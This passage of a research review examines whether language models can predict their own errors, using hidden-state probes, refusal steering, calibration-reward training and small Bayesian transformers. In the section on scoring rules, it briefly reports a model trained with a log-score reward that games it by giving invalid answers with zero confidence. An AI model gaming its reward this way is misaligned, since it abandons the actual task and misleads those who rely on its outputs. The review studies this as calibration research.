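4. All of that plus the category (well-known, obscure or recent).

The fourth is the strictest because it includes a human judgement of how hard the question should be. The margin is the probe's accuracy at its best layer minus the best baseline's accuracy.

### Margins over the question alone

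| ConfabQA | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer or not: probe | 82.4% | 89.7% | 94.3% |
| Best question-only baseline | 80.0% | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| Margin (points) | +2.4 | +1.7 | +2.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer: probe | 89.4% | 83.9% | 95.8% |
| Best question-only baseline | 82.0% | 67.6% | 93.6% |
| Margin (points) | +7.4 | +16.3 | +2.2 |

The probe on Qwen reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 70% for always predicting failure, but most of that advantage disappears when the baseline is given the question's category. On older questions the probe's margin was 3.0 points, and on obscure ones it scored 2.5 points below the best baseline. Results varied by 3 to 6 points across the five parts of the data, so for this model and these questions, the state before the answer adds little or nothing to predictions of correctness.

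The probe did better at predicting whether a failure would be a refusal or a wrong answer. Qwen refused only recent questions, so Kazei repeated the test on those alone, and the margin rose to 9.6 points. Llama's margin of 2.2 points is within the variation between parts. Llama refused about 500 of the 544 questions it failed, leaving only about 44 wrong answers to distinguish from refusals.

Choosing the best of 29 layers (the input embedding and 28 blocks in Qwen) inflates every margin a little. When Kazei shuffled the labels, the average margin was 0.6 points and 95% of margins were below 1.3. Layer selection therefore can't explain the 7.4-point margin, but it may explain a good part of the margins around 2 points.

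The grading matters more. Qwen3-1.7B graded all three models' answers, including its own. A much larger Google system with web search agreed with it on 87% of Qwen's answers, but reclassified 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers. The two categories are hard to separate because an answer can open like a refusal and then state something false. For example, Qwen graded one answer as a refusal even though it said that there was no US Treasury Secretary as of January 2025. With the stricter labels, the probe's margin over the word baseline fell from 7.7 points to 3.9. There is also a problem with the questions, since 107 of the 488 "recent" ones concern facts from before the stated cutoff, by their own dates.

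The first word of the response is also a simpler predictor of refusal than the probe. In a sample of 30 refusals and 30 wrong answers to recent questions, all the refusals opened with refusal words such as "As" or "There", and only three of the wrong answers did. Checking the first word would have classified 95% of this sample correctly, compared with 87% for the probe on recent questions. Qwen's probe worked best at the last layer, where the hidden state is one linear step from the logits for the first word. The model always wrote its most probable token, so this hidden state already determined the first word. A fifth baseline that used the model's first-token probabilities would show whether the probe adds anything to them.

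### Llama's larger margin

The results were different on two existing trivia sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. Kazei drew 30 random samples from each set, and in each sample the model had answered half the questions correctly. Llama's margin for correctness averaged 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B.

Kazei tested several explanations for Llama's larger margins. Llama is bigger than Qwen3-1.7B, but size is probably not the reason, because Qwen3-4B is bigger still and had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. The probe might instead have been detecting refusals, which counted as failures, since Llama refused 63% of PopQA questions and Qwen3-1.7B refused 2%. Excluding refusals lowered Llama's margins only to 20.8 and 17.7 points.

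The labels were another possible cause. For the main comparison, a program counted an answer as right if it contained the expected text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer* that labels based on keyword matching can create a probe signal that survives transfer to new data. When Kazei switched to the judge's labels, Llama's margin on TriviaQA rose, and Llama remained ahead of Qwen on both sets.

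Kazei concludes that Llama's hidden states contain much more information about correctness. The figures with refusals left out make this less clear.

| Refusals left out | Probe | Best question-only baseline | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 79.2% | 75.9% | +3.3 |
| PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 82.4% | 61.6% | +20.8 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 69.4% | 60.0% | +9.4 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2% | 56.5% | +17.7 |

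On PopQA, Llama's probe is only 3 points more accurate than Qwen's. The other 14 points of the gap between their margins over the question-only baseline arise because the question alone predicts Llama's errors much worse than Qwen's. The lower baseline therefore accounts for most of the gap on PopQA, although Kazei says it doesn't explain the gap. Qwen's errors may be easier to predict because it guesses where Llama refuses. PopQA's questions come from templates, and some kinds are easier to guess than others, so the type of question would predict which of Qwen's guesses succeed. Llama's margin still shows that its hidden states contain information that these baselines can't get from the question.

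Kazei's preferred explanation is Llama's training. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage in which Meta found questions the model answered confidently but wrongly and trained it to refuse them. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Nobody has tested this explanation. Llama differs from Qwen in many other ways, so a proper test would train the same base model with and without such a stage.

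### Moving a probe to another dataset

A probe that detects something general about the model should keep working on new questions. Kazei trained a correctness probe on each of the three datasets and applied it unchanged to the other two. Llama's probes beat the majority class (always predicting the more common outcome) by 18.9 points on average within a dataset and by 15.2 points after transfer, so they kept 81% of that margin. The margins of 21 to 25 points are over question-only baselines, so the 81% doesn't apply to them. After transfer, Gemma's probes fell from 13.1 points above the majority class to 7.0 below it, and Qwen's fell from 8.7 above to 1.2 below.

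Refusals may explain much of Llama's success here, since Kazei left them in for this test. On ConfabQA, Llama gave 240 right answers, about 500 refusals and only about 44 wrong answers. A probe that only recognised coming refusals would score about 94%, and the probes trained on PopQA and TriviaQA scored 94.0% and 93.8%. On PopQA, such a probe would score about 76%, well below the majority class at 87.3%, and the probe trained on ConfabQA scored 79.8%. But the probe trained on TriviaQA scored above 87.3% on PopQA, which it couldn't do by recognising refusals alone, so some information about correctness probably transfers too. Repeating the test without refusals would show how much of this information transfers.

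### Pushing the model towards a refusal

Kazei also tested whether the refusal direction affects what Qwen3-1.7B writes. Kazei added a vector along the probe's direction once, to the last-layer state at the last prompt token, and then let the model write normally. The vector sizes in the table are relative to the typical length of the hidden state, and each group has 30 questions.

| What the model did originally | Measure | No push | Towards refusal (0.9×) | Away from refusal (1.2×) |
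|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered wrongly | Opens with refusal words | 10% | 97% | 0% |
| Answered wrongly | Refuses | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Refused | Refuses | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Refused | Answers wrongly | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Answered correctly | Still correct | 100% | 57% | 93% |

The push towards refusal changed the opening of the answer almost every time, but only 30% of the wrong answers became refusals. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), the model originally named Luis Llosa. After the push, it began "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez. Kazei got similar results by forcing the first word without changing the hidden state. Forcing "As" turned 37% of the wrong answers into refusals, and forcing "No" turned 27%. The push therefore seems to work by setting the first word, after which the model continues as it would from any such opening.

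Pushing the model away from refusal mostly produced wrong answers, so the model had not been withholding facts it could have given. Nearly all the right answers stayed right under this push. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the answer opens rather than what the model knows. That is mostly fair, although pushing towards refusal at 0.9× made 30% of the originally right answers wrong.

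Random vectors of the same length produced refusals in at most 13% of cases. Kazei found two other directions with nearly the same effect as the probe's. One came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The other came from directly optimising for refusal openings. The three directions are 50° to 81° apart, which is another reason not to infer from a large angle that two directions have separate functions. The autoencoder had no comparable feature for wrong answers, which looked like ordinary attempts to answer.

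Pushing along the correctness direction did not make the model more accurate. The strongest push turned 17% of wrong answers into right ones, but so did an equally strong push in the opposite direction. In Gemma, moderate pushes towards refusal converted 30–40% of wrong answers, compared with 3–20% for pushes in random directions. Llama gave only 12 wrong answers to recent questions, too few for a clear test.

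### Stronger and weaker controls

Kazei's baselines may underestimate how much the question reveals, because word counts and simple features represent text crudely. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) turned each question into a vector using a small language encoder, with 23 million parameters and no information about the model under test. A classifier using these vectors predicted the errors of Llama-3-8B with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83, depending on the dataset. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the encoder reached 0.83 and a probe on Llama's own states reached 0.89. On subject areas missing from the training data, the encoder fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70. Much of the original score came from recognising the topic, but the probe's lead over the encoder grew from 6 points to 13.

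How well the question alone predicts a model's errors depends on the task. *HARISSA* (2026), which uses probes to decide how to run local models, reports that a text classifier predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A probe on the model's state before the answer did better than the classifier on every task.

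Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B would write a working program for each of 444 programming tasks. At the last prompt token, the probe had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. With the linear effect of length removed from every dimension of the hidden state, the probe still reached 0.842. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training data, so the result isn't inflated by picking the best layer on the test set.

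The probe clearly detects more than length, but length only weakly indicates difficulty. The tasks are labelled easy, medium or hard, and a baseline that used those labels would be closer to Kazei's strictest baseline. The model was also limited to 1,024 tokens per program, so the probe may partly predict which tasks need a long solution.

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) compared a probe with a signal from the model's output. They wrote physics problems in groups of four that differed only in an irrelevant detail. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B answered 36 joules every time, but its probability for that answer fell by almost two thirds when the floor area grew from 10 to 80 square metres. The probe had to predict which groups would show a large drop, so it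 measured sensitivity to irrelevant details rather than correctness.

The sensitivity probe had an AUROC of 0.760 at the best of 28 layers, well above the 0.651 of a classifier trained on the words. A classifier using the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities reached 0.727. The difference of 0.033 between the probe and the entropy classifier has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the two can't be distinguished with 135 groups. A probe trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly scored 0.766 on the same task, so the sensitivity probe may largely be detecting difficulty.

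Villuri and colleagues found that output probabilities can contain most of the information a probe finds, even when the model's answers look useless. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although only half the conclusions followed. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" achieved an AUROC of 0.887 without any training, and moving the cutoff raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the logit difference.

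They also checked how much of the probe's success came from the wording of the conclusion. With the premises removed, a probe still reached 0.817, probably because some false conclusions sound implausible on their own. When the false conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises reached 0.915. The result with swapped roles is much better evidence that the model had computed whether the conclusion followed.

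Another way to rule out question difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Across questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did, but the hidden states still helped somewhat to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. This test can't use the state that Kazei probed, because that state comes before the first token and is identical for both answers. A probe of later states can take a new shortcut by relying on the text the model has already written. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied long mathematical reasoning by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They found an AUROC of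 0.81 for a probe and 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used only features of the text.

### Shared parts for uncertainty and recall

Interventions can also test whether a probe's reading depends on the model's knowledge. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also produce the information a confidence probe reads. They used eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 13 billion parameters and five datasets that mostly require factual recall. They had each model answer every question 32 times, then trained a probe on its last layer to predict the share of correct answers. They kept the models fixed, unlike work that trains a model and probe together.

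The main test was a form of patching. The researchers blanked out the subject of a question, such as the name in "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", which reduced both the probability of the right answer and the probe's confidence. They then restored one hidden state at a time from the normal run. If the same parts serve both purposes, a state that recovers half of the lost probability should recover half of the lost confidence:

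(m_restored − m_blanked) / (m_normal − m_blanked) = (p_restored − p_blanked) / (p_normal − p_blanked)

Here m is the probability of the right answer's first token and p is the probe's output. In most cases, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in m. In a second test, the researchers switched off one attention step or feed-forward network at a time. The change in the probe's output predicted the change in accuracy less well (a median R² of 0.33), but better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

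Teplica and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and recall mostly share the same parts of the model, but some of this overlap is built into the method. The probe reads the same final state from which the model produces its first answer token, so most interventions that stop information about the subject from reaching that state will affect both recall and the probe's output. Blanking the subject also removes it from the question, so even a probe that only recognised famous names would lose confidence. A question-only baseline would respond to the missing name in the same way, so it wouldn't settle whether the probe reads the model or the question.

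The exceptions are more informative about what the probe reads. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer, which is also "Google". The researchers left out questions where the right answer had a probability below 5%, because there was almost nothing to recover. In some of those cases the model was confidently wrong, and the probe's confidence seemed to depend on the same computation that produced the wrong answer. A probe that relies on the model's recall process can therefore be confident when the model is wrong.

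## What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

Most of the probes in the previous section were used on models not trained to judge their own accuracy, and some probes still gave high confidence when the model was wrong. Training the model itself might help. It can also improve discrimination, unlike the recalibration formulas that Shen fitted after training, which left the ranking of answers unchanged.

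In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned ten open models to predict their own accuracy. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. On other questions, they tracked output consistency more closely, so a model that reliably chose the same wrong option still predicted high accuracy.

### Accuracy and consistency on one question

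Nine of the ten models have 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the other, Microsoft's phi-4, has 14 billion. The questions came from MedMCQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and a set of 120,000 generated arithmetic problems such as "What is 48213 * 87?". There were five datasets, counting versions with four and ten options separately.

Yax and colleagues split each dataset by topic and used about 90% of the questions for training. The medical test questions covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin, and the MMLU-Pro test questions covered computer science, history and philosophy. The arithmetic test questions were multiplications by a single digit. The models had trained on longer multiplications and on additions and subtractions of single digits, so the arithmetic test was much closer to its training data than the other tests were to theirs. The researchers also chose splits so that the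 models were about equally accurate on the training and test questions.

Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency depends on the probabilities p of all M options:

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ p log p

It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option.

| Probabilities on four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
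|---|---|---|
| 95% on the right option, the rest spread evenly | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 95% on one wrong option, the rest spread evenly | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 25% on each | 0.25 | 0 |

In the second row, each of the other three options gets 1.67%, so the entropy H is 0.253. Dividing by log 4 (1.386) gives 0.183, so consistency is 0.82. A predictor whose output tracks consistency gives the first two rows the same confidence and will be confidently wrong on the second.

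The researchers recorded each model's accuracy on every question. They then added adapters (small sets of extra weights) to the model and a linear probe to its last layer, and trained both to predict the recorded accuracy from the question and options alone. With the adapters in place, the network can no longer answer questions, so it is a separate predictor built from the model rather than a model that answers and reports its confidence.

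### From 0.04 to 0.73

Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test questions. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73, and the improvement held for every model and dataset.

The first figure comes from a percentage the model wrote and the second from a probe, so training is not the only difference between them. The chat models also received the "before" question as raw text, without their usual formatting, which may have made their percentages worse. A probe on the unmodified model would show how much of the gain comes from fine-tuning.

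After training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on the medical test questions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on questions the model reliably got right and on many where its accuracy was close to zero, so plotting confidence against accuracy gave a U shape. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of answers spread evenly over four options. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

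The other models mostly showed the same pattern. On the medical and MMLU-Pro tests, the correlation with consistency was higher than the correlation with accuracy by 0.12 on average, but on arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27.

Consistency is reasonable to learn, because a competent model is usually right when it is consistent. But it can be measured without training, from the option probabilities in a single run. Yax and colleagues don't report how well raw consistency predicts accuracy, and Qwen3.5-9B's two medical correlations only place that figure between 0.56 and 0.96. Training may therefore have added little on unfamiliar topics.

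### Distance and the course of training

Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets to check whether arithmetic is a subject in which models can predict their accuracy regardless of training. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency on medical and MMLU-Pro questions. The predictions of models trained on those two types of question followed consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic. The results depended on how familiar the questions were.

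They then measured how far each of the 38,581 test questions was from the training data. They used a small embedding model to turn the questions into vectors, and averaged each test question's cosine distance to the 100 nearest training questions. As distance grew, the predictions moved away from accuracy and towards consistency. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation. Some of that probably reflects the difference between arithmetic and everything else, because the test questions closest to the training data were arithmetic.

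On medical and MMLU-Pro questions, the predictions followed consistency early in training, on both training and test questions. With more training, they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but kept following consistency on the test questions. On arithmetic, the consistency stage was very short.

Outside arithmetic, the clearest evidence that predictions track accuracy comes from questions the model had trained on, where it could have memorised the targets. The model has not been tested on new questions from the trained subjects, such as surgery or pathology. If its predictions followed accuracy on those questions, it would have learned something about how well it does in a subject, but if they followed consistency instead, it would have learned little beyond the individual questions.

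A probe at the last layer might merely copy the output probabilities, which that layer produces directly. To test this, the researchers also retrained everything with the probe at the middle layer. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55. Consistency tracking did not change, but accuracy tracking on arithmetic almost disappeared, its advantage falling from 0.27 to 0.02. Information about consistency is evidently available well before the output, while accuracy tracking seems to need the later layers.

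Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking "first-person" metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. They call accuracy tracking "third-person", because an outside observer could also learn from examples which questions the model gets right. This is plausible, but they didn't train one model to predict another's accuracy and consistency. If another model could predict consistency as well as the model itself does, consistency tracking would be no more first-person than accuracy tracking.

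They also suggest that a model may not be able to detect errors it makes consistently, since its internal state can look the same for a firmly held false belief as for a true one. Their experiment can't settle this because the model predicted its accuracy before answering. The error-detection study by Kumaran and colleagues suggests that some confident errors may be easier to catch after the model has answered.

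### Training Gemma on its own success rate

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B to state better confidence figures in its ordinary text. The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. The number of correct answers to each question set its target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most frequent answer followed by that figure.

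The preregistered version failed. Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most frequent answer was right, to avoid teaching wrong answers. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model could do well in training by always writing 95%. On 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, an outcome for which the preregistered rule was to stop.

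Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the preregistration. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers but with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the gain came from the targets, not from practice with the format. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7%, but it had fallen just as far with the filter, so the wrong answers in the training data probably did not cause the drop.

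The trained model almost always states a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave 5% and 77.1% of those it gave 95%, for an ECE of about 0.18. It states these extremes because, in its training data, it had answered 85% of the questions either correctly or incorrectly on all ten attempts. A probe on a middle layer of the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.837, so the stated confidence is still less informative than a probe's output.

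Cacioli describes the method as compressing agreement between ten samples into one stated figure, and compares the result with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves. However, the ten-sample score is the share of correct answers, so it requires an answer key and can't be used when the answer is unknown. It estimates accuracy in Yax and colleagues' sense. Agreement would be the share of samples that match the most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so training on it would teach the model to state 95% confidence in an error it always repeats.

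In the test outside the training domain, which used 498 MMLU questions, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy apparently rose too, from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the trained model wrote its answers in a different format and Cacioli used a different program to read them, so this needs replication. Neither test separates errors the model repeats from errors that vary between samples, because either kind can leave a question with no right answers in ten samples.

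### Rewards that include the Brier score

Reinforcement learning offers another route. The model writes several responses to each question, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The usual rule for reasoning models gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

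R = y − (q − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. The reward favours honest confidence and accurate answers together, as a short calculation shows:

1. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².
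2. This is highest at q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success.
3. With q = p, the expected reward simplifies to p². This grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Step 3 fails for some other scoring rules. With the logarithmic score, a model that gives an answer with a 25% chance of being right, and states 25% confidence, has an expected reward of −0.31. It would earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues tested this by having models guess the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic model didn't fall into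 giving invalid answers and did only slightly worse than the Brier model.

The main experiment trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions were missing one or both of those paragraphs, so the model had to learn when its evidence was incomplete. On standard HotpotQA questions, ECE was 0.37 with the usual reward and 0.03 with RLCR, while AUROC was 0.50 and 0.69. Accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%).

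They also tested the trained model on six datasets from outside the training domain.

| Test set | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, usual reward | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
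| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

With the usual reward, AUROC was 0.50 on all six, so RLCR taught the model something that carries over. The level of confidence carried over less well. ECE was lowest on TriviaQA, where accuracy was close to that on HotpotQA, and highest on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was lowest and highest. The model was overconfident on SimpleQA, where stating 12% for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.11, better than the model's 0.24. On CommonsenseQA it was mostly underconfident, since a model that is right 91% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 9 points on average. The model's confidence seems to stay closer to its training levels than its accuracy does.

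A version trained on mathematics did worse on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.52 and an ECE of 0.54. This fits the effect of distance that Yax and colleagues found, because HotpotQA is much closer to SimpleQA than mathematics is.

The reward affected calibration more than did the discussion of uncertainty that the model wrote before giving its confidence. Leaving out that discussion at test time raised RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.09, while adding it to the model trained with the usual reward lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also improved calibration on HotpotQA for two other small models. ECE was 0.09 instead of 0.38 for OLMo-2-7B, and 0.23 instead of 0.36 for Qwen3-8B.

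Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error outside the training domain often remains high. In one check, they sampled several answers per question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the sum should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 elsewhere. Because this check relies on the model's answers varying, it can't detect overconfidence in a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

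Two later methods build on this work. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and adds confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state confidence both before and after reasoning. After training on mathematics, its 7-billion-parameter model had a lower ECE on GPQA and TriviaQA than the best method that gives a single confidence figure. The paper treats SimpleQA separately, as a more extreme change of domain.

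### A smaller gap in Llama-3-8B

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is the same as RLCR's reward, because 1 − (q − 1)² equals 2q − q².

Average stated confidence fell from 86.9% before training to 40.3% after, while accuracy barely changed (34.5% to 35.8%). The overconfidence gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy, shrank from 0.523 to 0.045. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The paper reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.383 before training, but ECE can't be smaller than the gap for the same answers, so at least one of the two figures must come from different answers or a different calculation.

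Training also improved discrimination, and the correlation between stated confidence and the model's success rate over repeated attempts rose from 0.18 to 0.52. Lowering every stated confidence by the same amount could produce a small gap between confidence and accuracy, but it would not raise this correlation. In a separate comparison, ECE was 0.036 with training and 0.185 with temperature scaling. Platt scaling would have been a stronger baseline, because temperature scaling works poorly for a model that is right only about a quarter of the time.

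The overall gap also understates the errors on individual datasets, because overconfidence on some cancels underconfidence on others. According to the paper's figures for each dataset, the trained model's average confidence was about 16 points too high on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it was right 28% of the time, and about 21 points too low on TriviaQA, where it was right 68% of the time. RLCR's confidence was also too high on SimpleQA and too low on CommonsenseQA.

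Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. They gave the largest reward for a right answer without the marker and the largest penalty for a wrong answer without it. The share of wrong answers with the marker in their reasoning rose from 39% to 76%, but the share of right answers with it also rose, from about 8% to 36%.

The stated-confidence experiment used five datasets of factual questions, and the paper doesn't label any of them as outside the training domain. The results therefore provide little evidence about confident errors on unfamiliar topics. Damani et al. and Cacioli tested other domains but scored all errors together. Of these studies, only the one by Yax et al. separates accuracy from consistency outside the training domain, and it used a probe and multiple-choice questions.

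Researchers could easily add the same separation to the others. They could take questions from a new domain, sample ten answers to each, keep the questions on which at least nine answers agree, and calculate the AUROC of stated confidence on those alone. A model that had learned only to report its consistency would score about 0.5.

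## Small transformers trained where the correct posterior is known

Some researchers train tiny models from scratch on artificial sequences whose probabilities they set, because nobody knows how much weight the evidence in ordinary text deserves. At every step, Bayes' rule then gives the exact posterior, which is the correct belief given the evidence so far. The researchers can compare this posterior with the model's output and hidden states.

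These models have the same kind of attention and feed-forward layers as Llama or Qwen, but they are not general language models. The models in the two main studies have about 2.7 million and 4,051 parameters, compared with 8 billion for Llama-3.1-8B. Each was trained on only one kind of puzzle, written in arbitrary symbols, and could not answer a question in English.

Training pushes such a model towards Bayes' rule. The loss at each step is −log of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones given everything seen so far, which are the Bayesian predictions. A perfect learner would match them on any task of this kind, so the experiments test how close a real transformer gets.

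### Eliminating possibilities

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call tasks where the correct posterior is known "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one of them, every sequence uses a new, randomly chosen secret code that pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The model sees the pairs one at a time and has to predict the output for each new input. There are 20! possible codes (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) and training covered fewer than 10 million, so the model can't have memorised them.

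The first elimination step goes as follows:

1. Before any pair appears, all 20! codes are equally likely. Each output has a probability of 1/20, and the entropy is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits.
2. The model sees input 7 paired with output 12. This pair has a likelihood of 1 under the 19! codes that contain it and 0 under all the others, so Bayes' rule leaves 19! equally likely codes.
3. For a new input, each of the 19 unused outputs appears in 18! of those codes. Its probability is 18!/19! = 1/19, or 5.3%, and output 12 has a probability of 0.
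4. The entropy is now log₂ 19 = 4.25 bits, a drop of 0.07.

The drops get larger as fewer candidate outputs remain. Agarwal and colleagues describe each drop as a full bit, but only the last one, from two candidates to one, is that large.

Across all positions in 2,000 new codes, the entropy of the model's prediction differed from the exact entropy by an average of 0.003 bits. A model that ignored the pairs would be off by about 1.1 bits, and the smallest drop in entropy is 0.07 bits, so the model's predictions clearly reflect each pair.

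A model that ruled out the wrong output would still have exactly the right entropy, because it would spread its probability evenly over 19 outputs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence, which is zero only if the model's distribution and the correct posterior are identical. It averaged 0.0008 nats (natural-log units) for inputs not yet shown to the model, so the model was ruling out the right outputs.

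The task doesn't require much weighing of evidence, though. Each pair either rules out a code or doesn't, so the model needs only a list of used outputs. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence through a fixed-size memory, did almost as well, with an error of 0.009 bits.

Each layer of the transformer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Agarwal and colleagues removed these heads one at a time to find out which parts of the model matter. Removing one head in the first layer did far more damage than removing any other, and many later heads were partly redundant. Removing any whole layer raised the error more than tenfold.

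They argue that the important head sets up a separate direction for each possible symbol, and that later layers use these directions to suppress the eliminated symbols. Removing the head shows only that later layers need something it supplies. The evidence for separate directions is weak. The vectors that attention uses to look up symbols had an average absolute cosine of 0.052, compared with 0.082 in the paper's random baseline. But random 192-dimensional vectors should average about 0.058, so the model's vectors are only slightly closer to right angles than chance.

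### Tracking a hidden state

The second task uses evidence that comes in degrees. A hidden Markov model is a process with an unseen state that changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step. Agarwal and colleagues used five states and five symbols. They drew new probability tables for every sequence and gave them to the transformer in coded form at the start. The exact belief in state s after the symbol o at time t is

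αₜ(s) ∝ E(oₜ | s) Σ_s′ T(s | s′) αₜ₋₁(s′)

The sum uses T, the table of transition probabilities, to update the old belief for a possible change of state. E is the probability that state s emits the observed symbol. Suppose there are two states, each with a 90% chance of persisting at each step. A belief of 75% in the first state falls to 70% before the next symbol arrives. If that symbol is three times as likely under the first state as under the second, the odds in favor of the first state rise from 7:3 to 7:1, which is a belief of 87.5%.

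Agarwal and colleagues trained the transformer on sequences of 20 symbols and then tested it on longer ones. They also trained a version without attention in the top two of its nine layers and a purely feed-forward network of the same size.

| Average entropy error, in bits | 20 symbols | 30 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| No attention in the top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.555 | 1.79 |
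| Feed-forward network | 0.409 | not given | 0.402 |

The full transformer's error grew only gradually beyond the training length of 20 symbols. This suggests that it learned an update it can repeat, rather than a calculation that works only for 20 steps. This is somewhat surprising, because the model learns a separate vector for each position, and training on 20 symbols would normally leave the later vectors untrained. The version without late attention was nearly useless at 50 symbols, because its error was large relative to 2.32 bits, the maximum entropy of five possibilities.

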